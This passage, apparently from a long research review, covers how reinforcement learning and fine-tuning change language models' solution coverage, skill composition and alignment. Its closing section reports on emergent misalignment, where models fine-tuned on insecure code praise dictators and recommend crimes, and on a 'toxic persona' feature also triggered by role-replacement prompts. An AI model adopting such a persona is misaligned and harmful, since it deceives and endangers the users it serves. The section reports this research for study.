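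In the simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the correct response was almost absent for some prompts, so the overall test error levelled off under outcome rewards but kept falling under process rewards. By contrast, the parity model already produced a full correct solution in one in four attempts, although its most likely response was useless.

### How much earlier exposure is enough

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the contents of pre-training more systematically. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs of how quantities depend on each other. This let them set the number of operations and the story separately, so the same calculation could be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems and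 counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

In one experiment, pre-training contained problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems of that length but left pass@128 unchanged, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them in 128 attempts. On longer problems, the results of reinforcement learning depended on the problems used for it. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved.

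A separate experiment changed the story. Pre-training covered one type of story with up to 20 operations, but the second type appeared only in very simple problems with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both stories at every length. These were the results for the second story:

| Share of the second story in pre-training | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 0% | No transfer |
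| 0.1% | No transfer |
| 1% or more | Transfer, even to problems with 20 operations |

The gains in pass@128 reached 60%. Pre-training only had to include enough simple problems about the second story for the model to learn its basic vocabulary and relations, and no long ones were needed. Many of the model's correct solutions to the longer problems had a different structure from the solutions to problems about the first story, so it was not merely copying old solutions with new nouns.

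The experiment doesn't establish 1% as a general rule, because it doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount of data matters. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is up to 100 million tokens about one kind of story, and even 0.1% is up to 10 million. The theorems also use the probability of a correct response, which is different from the share of training data.

Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Mid-training is an extra stage of next-token prediction on problems chosen to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. For new problems of the same length, mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, a modest amount of mid-training followed by spending most of the computation on reinforcement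 learning worked better. On these harder problems, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on the harder problems by 4 to 5%. This effect is much smaller than the exponential saving in the theory of process rewards. But here the model could already find some correct solutions, and the step rewards mainly discouraged it from reaching right answers by invalid reasoning.

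### Facts the model did not know

Supervised fine-tuning can supply what the source model lacks, but for isolated facts this has a drawback. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on questions about people, places and other entities. They did not know its pre-training data, so they asked it each question with many different prompts and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

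The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than those it already knew. As it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because at that point the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Fine-tuning was most useful on facts that the model already knew but recalled unreliably.

Facts differ from the skills in Zhang and colleagues' experiments because one fact rarely helps a model derive another. A model that can add and subtract has the component skills for a long calculation, but knowing where one person was born doesn't help it work out where a stranger was born. Pre-training on other facts therefore can't make up for leaving out the ones the target task requires.

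### Composing known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) study whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine known skills into new ones. They taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of which changes a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or repeating every character. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could learn what they did only from this training.

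The next stage used nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), without showing their definitions. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the correct final string. As a comparison, the researchers used rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. They then tested every version on functions that had not appeared in this second stage:

| Second-stage training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
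|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that included pairs of functions raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to 15%. The starting model did not catch up when given more samples. On five functions, the model trained on single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points with one sample and by about 25 points with 1,024.

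The errors also changed after reinforcement learning on pairs. On three nested functions, the starting model ignored the nesting in more than half its responses and misunderstood it in more than a third. The trained model never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was applying one of the functions wrongly.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues first taught the model basic Countdown skills, then trained it with reinforcement learning only on strings. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely.

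Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a new skill, but whether it did depends on what counts as new. The starting model solved about 5% of the problems with three functions, so it could already combine functions occasionally. But it could not have reached 15% accuracy on problems with four functions just by choosing more carefully among solutions to its training problems, because none of those had four functions.

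Other studies also found that training on separate skills doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but the models almost always failed on problems that required combining two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

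The component skills are still necessary. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.9% on the hardest test after learning the component skills and then training on combined tasks with reinforcement learning, compared with 10.5% after supervised fine-tuning directly on combined tasks.

### When reinforcement learning fails to compose

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where knowing the parts was not enough, even when reinforcement learning included problems that combined them. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another open Alibaba model, and arithmetic on 11 numbers written as arbitrary symbols. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. The natural method is to work forwards on the first kind and backwards on the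 second.

They fine-tuned three versions on problems with two to five steps. One saw only forward solutions, one only backward solutions and one a random mixture. The table gives their pass@1 on an equal mix of both kinds of problem, with six to nine steps:

| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning on 2–5 steps | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
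| Then reinforcement learning on 6–9 steps | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

The model that started with both methods soon learned which to use for each problem. It then became more accurate at carrying them out, but only when it trained on problems harder than those in fine-tuning. The forward-only model never learned the backward method. Its accuracy on problems that asked for the starting number was 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after.

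That 10.7% is close to the 9% expected from random guessing among 11 symbols. A model that guessed independently on each attempt, with a 10.7% success rate, would have a pass@32 of about 97% without being able to solve anything. High solution coverage can therefore be worthless when the answer is easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every step, and long strings in Yuan and colleagues' task are very hard to guess.

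Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained several problems together, so that the answer to one appeared in the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five when fine-tuning had included chains of two, but produced no improvement when fine-tuning had included only separate problems. They note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The starting difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which the starting model sometimes solved, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more. Suppose a model passes an answer from one part to the next correctly 5% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It then solves 5% of chains of two, 0.25% of chains of three and about 0.0006% of chains of five. With 11 possible answers, the model would also be rewarded far more often for lucky guesses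 than for correct solutions, and reinforcing lucky guesses doesn't teach it to chain.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, supervised training on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40% with all 21 functions and 48% with the 11 that preserve a string's length. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%. Without the supervised stage, reinforcement learning stayed below 3%, even with twice the token budget of the two-stage method.

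Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds once a model has begun to compose. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) studied program-writing tasks with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They found that reinforcement learning preserved the depth of composition that supervised fine-tuning had produced but never increased it. The effect of fine-tuning depended on whether the examples could be solved by a shortcut. A handful of examples without shortcuts was enough, while ten times as many with shortcuts had no effect.

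*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reaches the opposite conclusion with a transformer whose whole pre-training distribution was known. Pre-training taught it to rewrite strings of symbols by simple rules. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with many more samples. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then levelled off, much as it did for Yuan and colleagues.

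Scale doesn't seem to remove the benefit of composed training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. It compared reinforcement learning on these pairs with reinforcement learning on the original problems, then tested both on chains of three:

| Model size | Original problems | Composed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
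| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The gain was 20 points even for the largest model. These models had unknown pre-training data and could already solve many of the chains, so the result is about improving composition rather than creating it.

### Where composition escapes the theorems

The experiments match the theorems when the model has to find a complete response that it almost never produces. Direct reinforcement learning failed on chains of four functions, on stories that pre-training barely covered and on problems that required an unknown method. Supplying a small set of suitable examples beforehand often changed the outcome, as expected if the difficulty is finding the first successes. In the graph puzzle, the coverage profile also predicted the results of repeated sampling better than KL divergence did, consistent with the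 theory for large N.

Composition is harder to fit into this account because learning to solve a hard problem can take much less training than the base model's coverage of it would suggest. Suppose a model applies each function correctly 90% of the time but passes the result to the next function correctly only 10% of the time. It would solve a pair of functions in 8% of attempts and a chain of five in about 0.006%. Training directly on chains of five would take about 17,000 samples per success, compared with 12 for pairs.

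Now suppose training on pairs raises the chance of passing on a result from 10% to 80%. Accuracy on pairs rises eightfold, to 65%, and accuracy on chains of five rises about 4,000-fold, to 24%, even though the model has never trained on them. This is consistent with the lower bounds on reward queries, which are for the worst case, where success on easy prompts need not help with hard ones. Here it does help, because both kinds of prompt use the same skill.

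A developer who wants to know whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a difficult task should therefore measure how often the base model solves both that task and the easiest problems that combine the same skills. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves in several, then choosing new ones as it improves.

Some combinations of skills are harder for a model to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented solutions to Countdown puzzles as trees whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and use tree shapes they had never seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Among trees of the same depth, they remained unreliable on those with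 most of the calculation in the right-hand branch. The number of skills in a problem is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will learn to combine them.

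## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

Researchers who can't see a released model's pre-training data can still compare its pass@k on the same tasks before and after post-training. If post-training only made existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should catch up as both versions get more attempts, whereas the trained version should stay ahead if it learned to solve new tasks.

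The starting model can even overtake the trained one. Suppose a base model solves every task 5% of the time, and after training it solves half the tasks 90% of the time and never solves the rest:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

Training has made this model nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has also put half the tasks out of reach.

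### Maths, code and images

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in many released models. Their main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Another group had already trained these models with reinforcement learning on maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained versions of each model the same prompts and sampled 128 to 1,024 responses to each problem on six maths benchmarks.

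The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Coding models and a model that reads images showed the same pattern, although their starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

Very few problems became solvable only after reinforcement learning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

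The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-style problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

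The first 150 training steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and lowered solution coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems. None of the six came close to reliably solving in one attempt the problems that the base model could solve in many, since the best pass@1 on the new problems was about 28%.

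The trained models give less varied responses, which might explain why extra attempts help them less. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of its much stronger R1 model, and the fine-tuned model beat its base model at every k, as the theory would suggest.

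These models are fairly small by current standards. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues report a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a more capable model that Mistral trained with reinforcement learning alone. Again, the trained model did not surpass its starting model at large k.

### Counting solutions gained and lost

A model's pass@k can fall even when it gains new solutions, if it loses more old ones. Wu and colleagues therefore count gains and losses separately. They define a model's empirical support as the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above a small threshold ε. They choose ε based on the number of samples, so that an answer above it is likely to appear at least once. Different lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer count as one solution.

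They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per problem on benchmarks in maths, science, logic, coding and factual knowledge. These are the totals for six models:

| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved by both versions | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
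| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

All six models kept at least 93% of the solutions that their starting models could find, and all lost more solutions than they gained. Chance explains some of the changes. An answer with a probability of 1 in 4,096 has a 63% chance of appearing in 4,096 samples, so one of two identical models would often find the answer when the other didn't. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the gap between 48 gains and 175 losses.

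Most of the starting models had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so they were not strictly base models, and reinforcement learning may have had less left to add. Gains and losses were closer to balanced for OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, which gained 83 solutions and lost 104 on maths problems.

The gains that did occur were mostly on two kinds of task. In the first, the starting model could already do the parts separately but rarely combined them, like the nested functions in the controlled experiments. In the second, the starting model was partly competent but didn't present its answers in the format the reward required.

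Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same Qwen model and dataset. On six maths benchmarks with 256 attempts per problem, supervised fine-tuning gained 101 solutions and lost 50, while reinforcement learning gained 48 and lost 112. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with DeepSeek's distilled model, because both methods started from the same model and used the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning still used more information, because its data included worked solutions.

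### Agents that use tools

Pre-training text contains a lot of mathematics and code, so base models may be unusually good at them. Agents have to call software tools and respond to the results over many turns, which is much rarer in ordinary text, so post-training might improve performance more on agent tasks than on mathematics or code.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models had between 3 and 35 billion parameters and made up to 128 attempts at each task. The three benchmarks were WebShop, which simulates an online shop, and BFCL and ACEBench, which require calling software functions.

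Base models often fail at tasks that require tool calls because they format the calls wrongly. Oh and colleagues gave eight base models a simple harness, with a general instruction and software that tolerated small formatting errors. The harness raised their average pass@32 on BFCL from 15% to 49%. It made post-trained models worse, so the researchers tested those with each benchmark's standard setup.

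With the harness, most base models eventually overtook their post-trained versions. These are the WebShop results for Gemma 4 31B:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Solution coverage was about 88% before post-training and 56% after it. The base model overtook the post-trained version after about three attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on WebShop, post-training increased solution coverage at every budget tested, up to 128 attempts. In general, larger base models overtook their post-trained versions after fewer attempts. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger base models contain more behaviours that are rare but useful, and so have more to lose in post-training.

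They summarize the effect in a number called the Sharpening Tax. For each model, they first calculate

S(K) = average of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1), for k from 1 to K − 1

S(K) measures how much a model benefits from repeated attempts. The tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a positive tax doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost solutions. For the base model that solves every task 5% of the time, the tax at K = 128 is about 0.15 if training leaves it solving half the tasks 90% of the time and the rest never. If training instead raises its success rate to 50% on every task, the tax is about 0.14, although the model can still solve everything and needs far fewer attempts. The pass@k curves are therefore better evidence of lost coverage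 than the tax.

In the main comparison, the post-trained models also ran with their thinking mode off, so they didn't reason at length before acting. This made the pairs easier to compare, but it removed an ability that post-training is meant to provide. Because the developers don't fully disclose their training methods, the results can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of post-training.

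A smaller experiment did isolate it. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with PPO. They then repeated the training with a higher sampling temperature on puzzles the model kept failing and a lower one on puzzles it usually solved:

| Sokoban | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.7% | 76.6% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% |
| PPO with adjusted temperatures | 61.1% | 69.7% |

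The adjusted method recovered about two thirds of the lost solution coverage and raised single-attempt accuracy. At least part of the loss therefore comes from how developers run reinforcement learning, and better exploration can reduce it.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) found that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do. They varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which an agent could interact with its environment. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts. They argue that several rounds of interaction let the agent combine steps in ways that repeated sampling from the base model can't reproduce.

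The two results are hard to reconcile. The effect may depend on how often the base model already completes the whole sequence of steps, as it did in the controlled experiments on composing skills. This is a more likely explanation than the type of training. Oh and colleagues mostly tested general-purpose post-training, whereas Zhai and Shao trained an agent specifically to use tools, but training specifically for Sokoban also reduced solution coverage.

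*KARL* (2026), which describes knowledge agents trained with reinforcement learning, also reports new capabilities. Its trained model scored higher with two attempts per task than the starting model did with 16, and it solved some tasks that the starting model had failed 16 times. These failures are weaker evidence of new capabilities, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 18.5% chance of failing 16 times in a row. The comparison also stopped at 16 attempts, and many of the crossings in other studies occurred after more attempts than that.

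### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if the reasoning is wrong. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would solve 23% of the problems with 256 attempts, 64% with 1,024 and 99.97% with 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that a starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 within 8,192 attempts and its trained version solved 83.3%, but those figures alone are weak evidence of which model reasons better.

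Guessing is likely to help the base model more, because its answers are more varied. Wu and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of the final answers, which is zero if a model always gives the same one. In one model, reinforcement learning cut this entropy from 1.30 to 0.66, although individual tokens became slightly less predictable. Part of the drop in answer entropy comes from the model becoming more accurate.

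Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a valid solution for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. The coding results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program must pass every test.

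These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but they cover few problems. Wu and colleagues cite Wen and others, who count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On that measure, reinforcement learning looks better than under pass@k, because it also makes valid reasoning more common. *Primitives and Paths* also warns against treating pass rates at large k as a perfect measure of the reasoning a base model can support.

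### Longer training and help from a teacher

Another objection is that researchers stopped training too soon. ProRL's developers trained a small model for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference policy. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that the trained model could solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved.

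Wu and colleagues tested two of the resulting models and found the 36 and 48 gains in the table above, alongside much larger losses. Four of the people who developed ProRL also co-wrote that study. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. Any overall total also depends on the choice of benchmarks. ProRL's gains were concentrated in a few kinds of puzzle, so a test of only those puzzles would show a clear expansion.

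*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates changes in reasoning from changes in format. Early in training, most of the improvement came from presenting answers in the required format. Over 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even when marking ignored format. The researchers also examined 29 school maths problems that a Qwen model solved after reinforcement learning but had previously got wrong when always choosing the likeliest token. With random sampling, the original model solved 60% of them within four attempts and all 29 within 64. Better reasoning on the first attempt therefore doesn't imply that the model couldn't find the solutions before training.

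*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent increase in solution coverage. The researchers sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability before starting reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times.

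Across five models and three maths benchmarks, training with a teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied 20 solutions per round, about 60 in all, which is far fewer than in normal distillation. As in the controlled experiments, a small set of demonstrations was enough to change the outcome. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have done this alone. Two of the three benchmarks were also AIME exams, where a model could get some answers right by luck in 256 attempts.

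### Matching reinforcement learning without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes the base model's good responses more frequent, better sampling from the base model should produce similar gains. Karan and Du test this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling from a power distribution, in which the probability of each whole response is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^α, with α greater than 1. At α = 4, a response that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

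The method uses no reward and doesn't change the model's weights, yet on some reasoning tasks it roughly matches the single-attempt accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. On those tasks, the base model must already have assigned higher probability to good responses than to bad ones, but ordinary sampling didn't exploit this.

The power distribution can't help when the base model prefers a wrong response. If the correct response is half as likely as a common mistake, α = 4 makes it one-sixteenth as likely as that mistake. Training with a reward can reverse the preference if it samples the correct response at least occasionally. Matching reinforcement learning on some benchmarks therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds nothing elsewhere. Sampling from a power distribution also takes extra computation for every response, whereas training happens only once.

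### In the base model, or findable at a usable cost

Every softmax model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the claim that a solution was already in the base model is true of any solution that can be written down. The claim is informative only if it says how many attempts the base model would need to produce the solution. The researchers make the same point on the website for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They expect that reinforcement learning, given millions of samples, can find a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, but probably not one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. They add that they are not claiming reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base.

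A starting model can need many more attempts than its post-trained version to solve the same problem. The developers of AceReason, a post-trained model, had reported four AIME 2024 problems that it solved within 64 attempts and its starting model did not. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120, with valid reasoning in each case.

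According to Wu and colleagues, the starting model's responses to AIME 2024 problems average about 13,600 tokens and AceReason's about 10,700. The starting model therefore uses about 70 million tokens for 5,120 attempts, while the trained model uses at most 700,000 for 64. The starting model's user must also be able to recognize the one correct answer among thousands. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do that, but many questions have no similar check. For users without one, reinforcement learning has made usable an ability that the starting model may already have had.

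Repeated failure is also weak evidence that a solution is missing. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The true rate could still be 0.1%, which would produce 1,024 straight failures 36% of the time and is high enough for reinforcement learning to use. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million straight failures per problem, and showing that it is below one in 10 billion takes about 30 billion. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) links poor pass@k in the base model to the amount of sampling that Foster and colleagues proved unavoidable, but no comparison of released models has used enough samples to tell whether a task needs that much.

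Undisclosed training data also make these comparisons harder to interpret. If a benchmark's problems and solutions were in the pre-training text, the base model's rare successes may be partly recall. If post-training included very similar tasks, the trained model's advantage may come from practice on them. Either kind of overlap could change where the curves cross.

The most striking achievements of current models are also the hardest to trace to a stage of training. In 2026, models from leading developers proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Oh and colleagues cite OpenAI's September report on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The pre-training text can't have contained complete proofs of these results, so the models can produce solutions that nobody had written down. But a new proof can combine known methods, and its existence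 doesn't show how often the base model would have found it.

None of these comparisons includes the base version of a leading 2026 model. Outside researchers can test one only if its developer releases the weights or gives them access, and they would have to give it the same tools and computation as the finished system. Oh and colleagues suggest that famous open problems may be solved by one unusual attempt rather than a reliable routine, which would make the variety of a base model's outputs valuable. Testing that idea would take a very large number of attempts, because even a million failed attempts at a proof would be consistent with a success rate of up to 3 in a million.

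## What alignment experiments show about coverage

In latent-concept models, alignment raises the weight of a behaviour that the base model already contains. If this is roughly right, coverage matters in two ways. Alignment training has to teach a wanted behaviour that is rare in the base model, as well as raise its weight. And if an unwanted behaviour is common in the base model, a little training on the wrong data can bring it out, and the model may fall back on it in situations that alignment training didn't include.

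### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and others fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples to make LIMA, which followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and learns from alignment which styles of response to use with people.

Lin and others (2023) compared base models with their aligned versions token by token. The two versions mostly agreed on the next token, and many of the differences were in stylistic words. Lin and others also wrote a prompt that made a base model follow instructions without fine-tuning.

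Two models can agree on most tokens and still behave very differently. Suppose a base model starts a refusal 1% of the time, and the rest of the refusal then follows almost automatically. An aligned model that always refuses differs from the base model at only one position in a 100-token response, yet it refuses 100 times as often.

Raghavendra and others (2024) and Lambert (2025) criticized the hypothesis because performance on many tasks levels off only after a lot of post-training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace these with a measure of program length:

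C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program can also use the weights θ of a pre-trained model

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the first length is large and the second is small. The program may contain compressed training examples, a small LoRA adapter or a compressed prompt, so LIMA's 1,000 examples and Lin's prompt can both be measured by program length. The definition is also compatible with the critics' view, because a higher score δ can require a longer program.

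Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers used the lengths of programs they built as upper bounds. They tested three models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction-following. In some cases, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model with only pre-training typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. A one-gigabyte program is hard to call superficial, since it is 7% of the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

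A short program also doesn't imply that the source model covers a response well enough to find it by sampling. If the compressor and decompressor share a language model, they can store a response of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half therefore takes about 13 bytes to store, plus the decompression code, but finding it by random sampling takes about 10³⁰ attempts. The measure also ignores the computation needed to find the program. A developer could spend months on reinforcement learning to produce a small adapter, and the result would still count as superficial under the hypothesis.

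### Emergent misalignment

If a little data can bring out good behaviour, it may also bring out bad behaviour. Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

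A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and others had selected and 6% on a set of 48 that they had registered in advance.

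The leading explanation is that training makes the model more likely to adopt a persona it already contains. Someone who hands over insecure code without a warning is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes it for a course. If the model represents the kind of author it is imitating, and uses that representation for every topic, then what it learns about the author from code will also change its answers about politics.

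Exact Bayesian updating predicts a much larger effect than Betley and others found. Suppose a malicious persona starts with a weight of one in a million and each example is only 1% more likely under it than under the rest of the mixture. Then 6,000 examples multiply its odds by 1.01⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶, which should give it almost all the weight. The measured rates of 6% and 20% suggest that fine-tuning updates the persona much more weakly, or that much of the change applies only to prompts like those in training.

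A rival explanation, which involves no inference about the author, is that training changes the weights in whatever directions reduce the loss on the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and others, who argue that models learn broad misalignment because it is easier for the optimizer to find than the narrow version. They had earlier found that different narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, change a model's internal activations in nearly the same direction.

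The two explanations may be compatible. If pre-training has already produced a compact representation of a harmful character, changing that one representation could be the easiest way to fit the bad examples.

### Looking for the persona inside the model

Several groups have looked for this representation with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature, the most effective feature for steering the original model towards misalignment. Among pre-training documents, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activated on prompts meant to replace the assistant's usual character with another.

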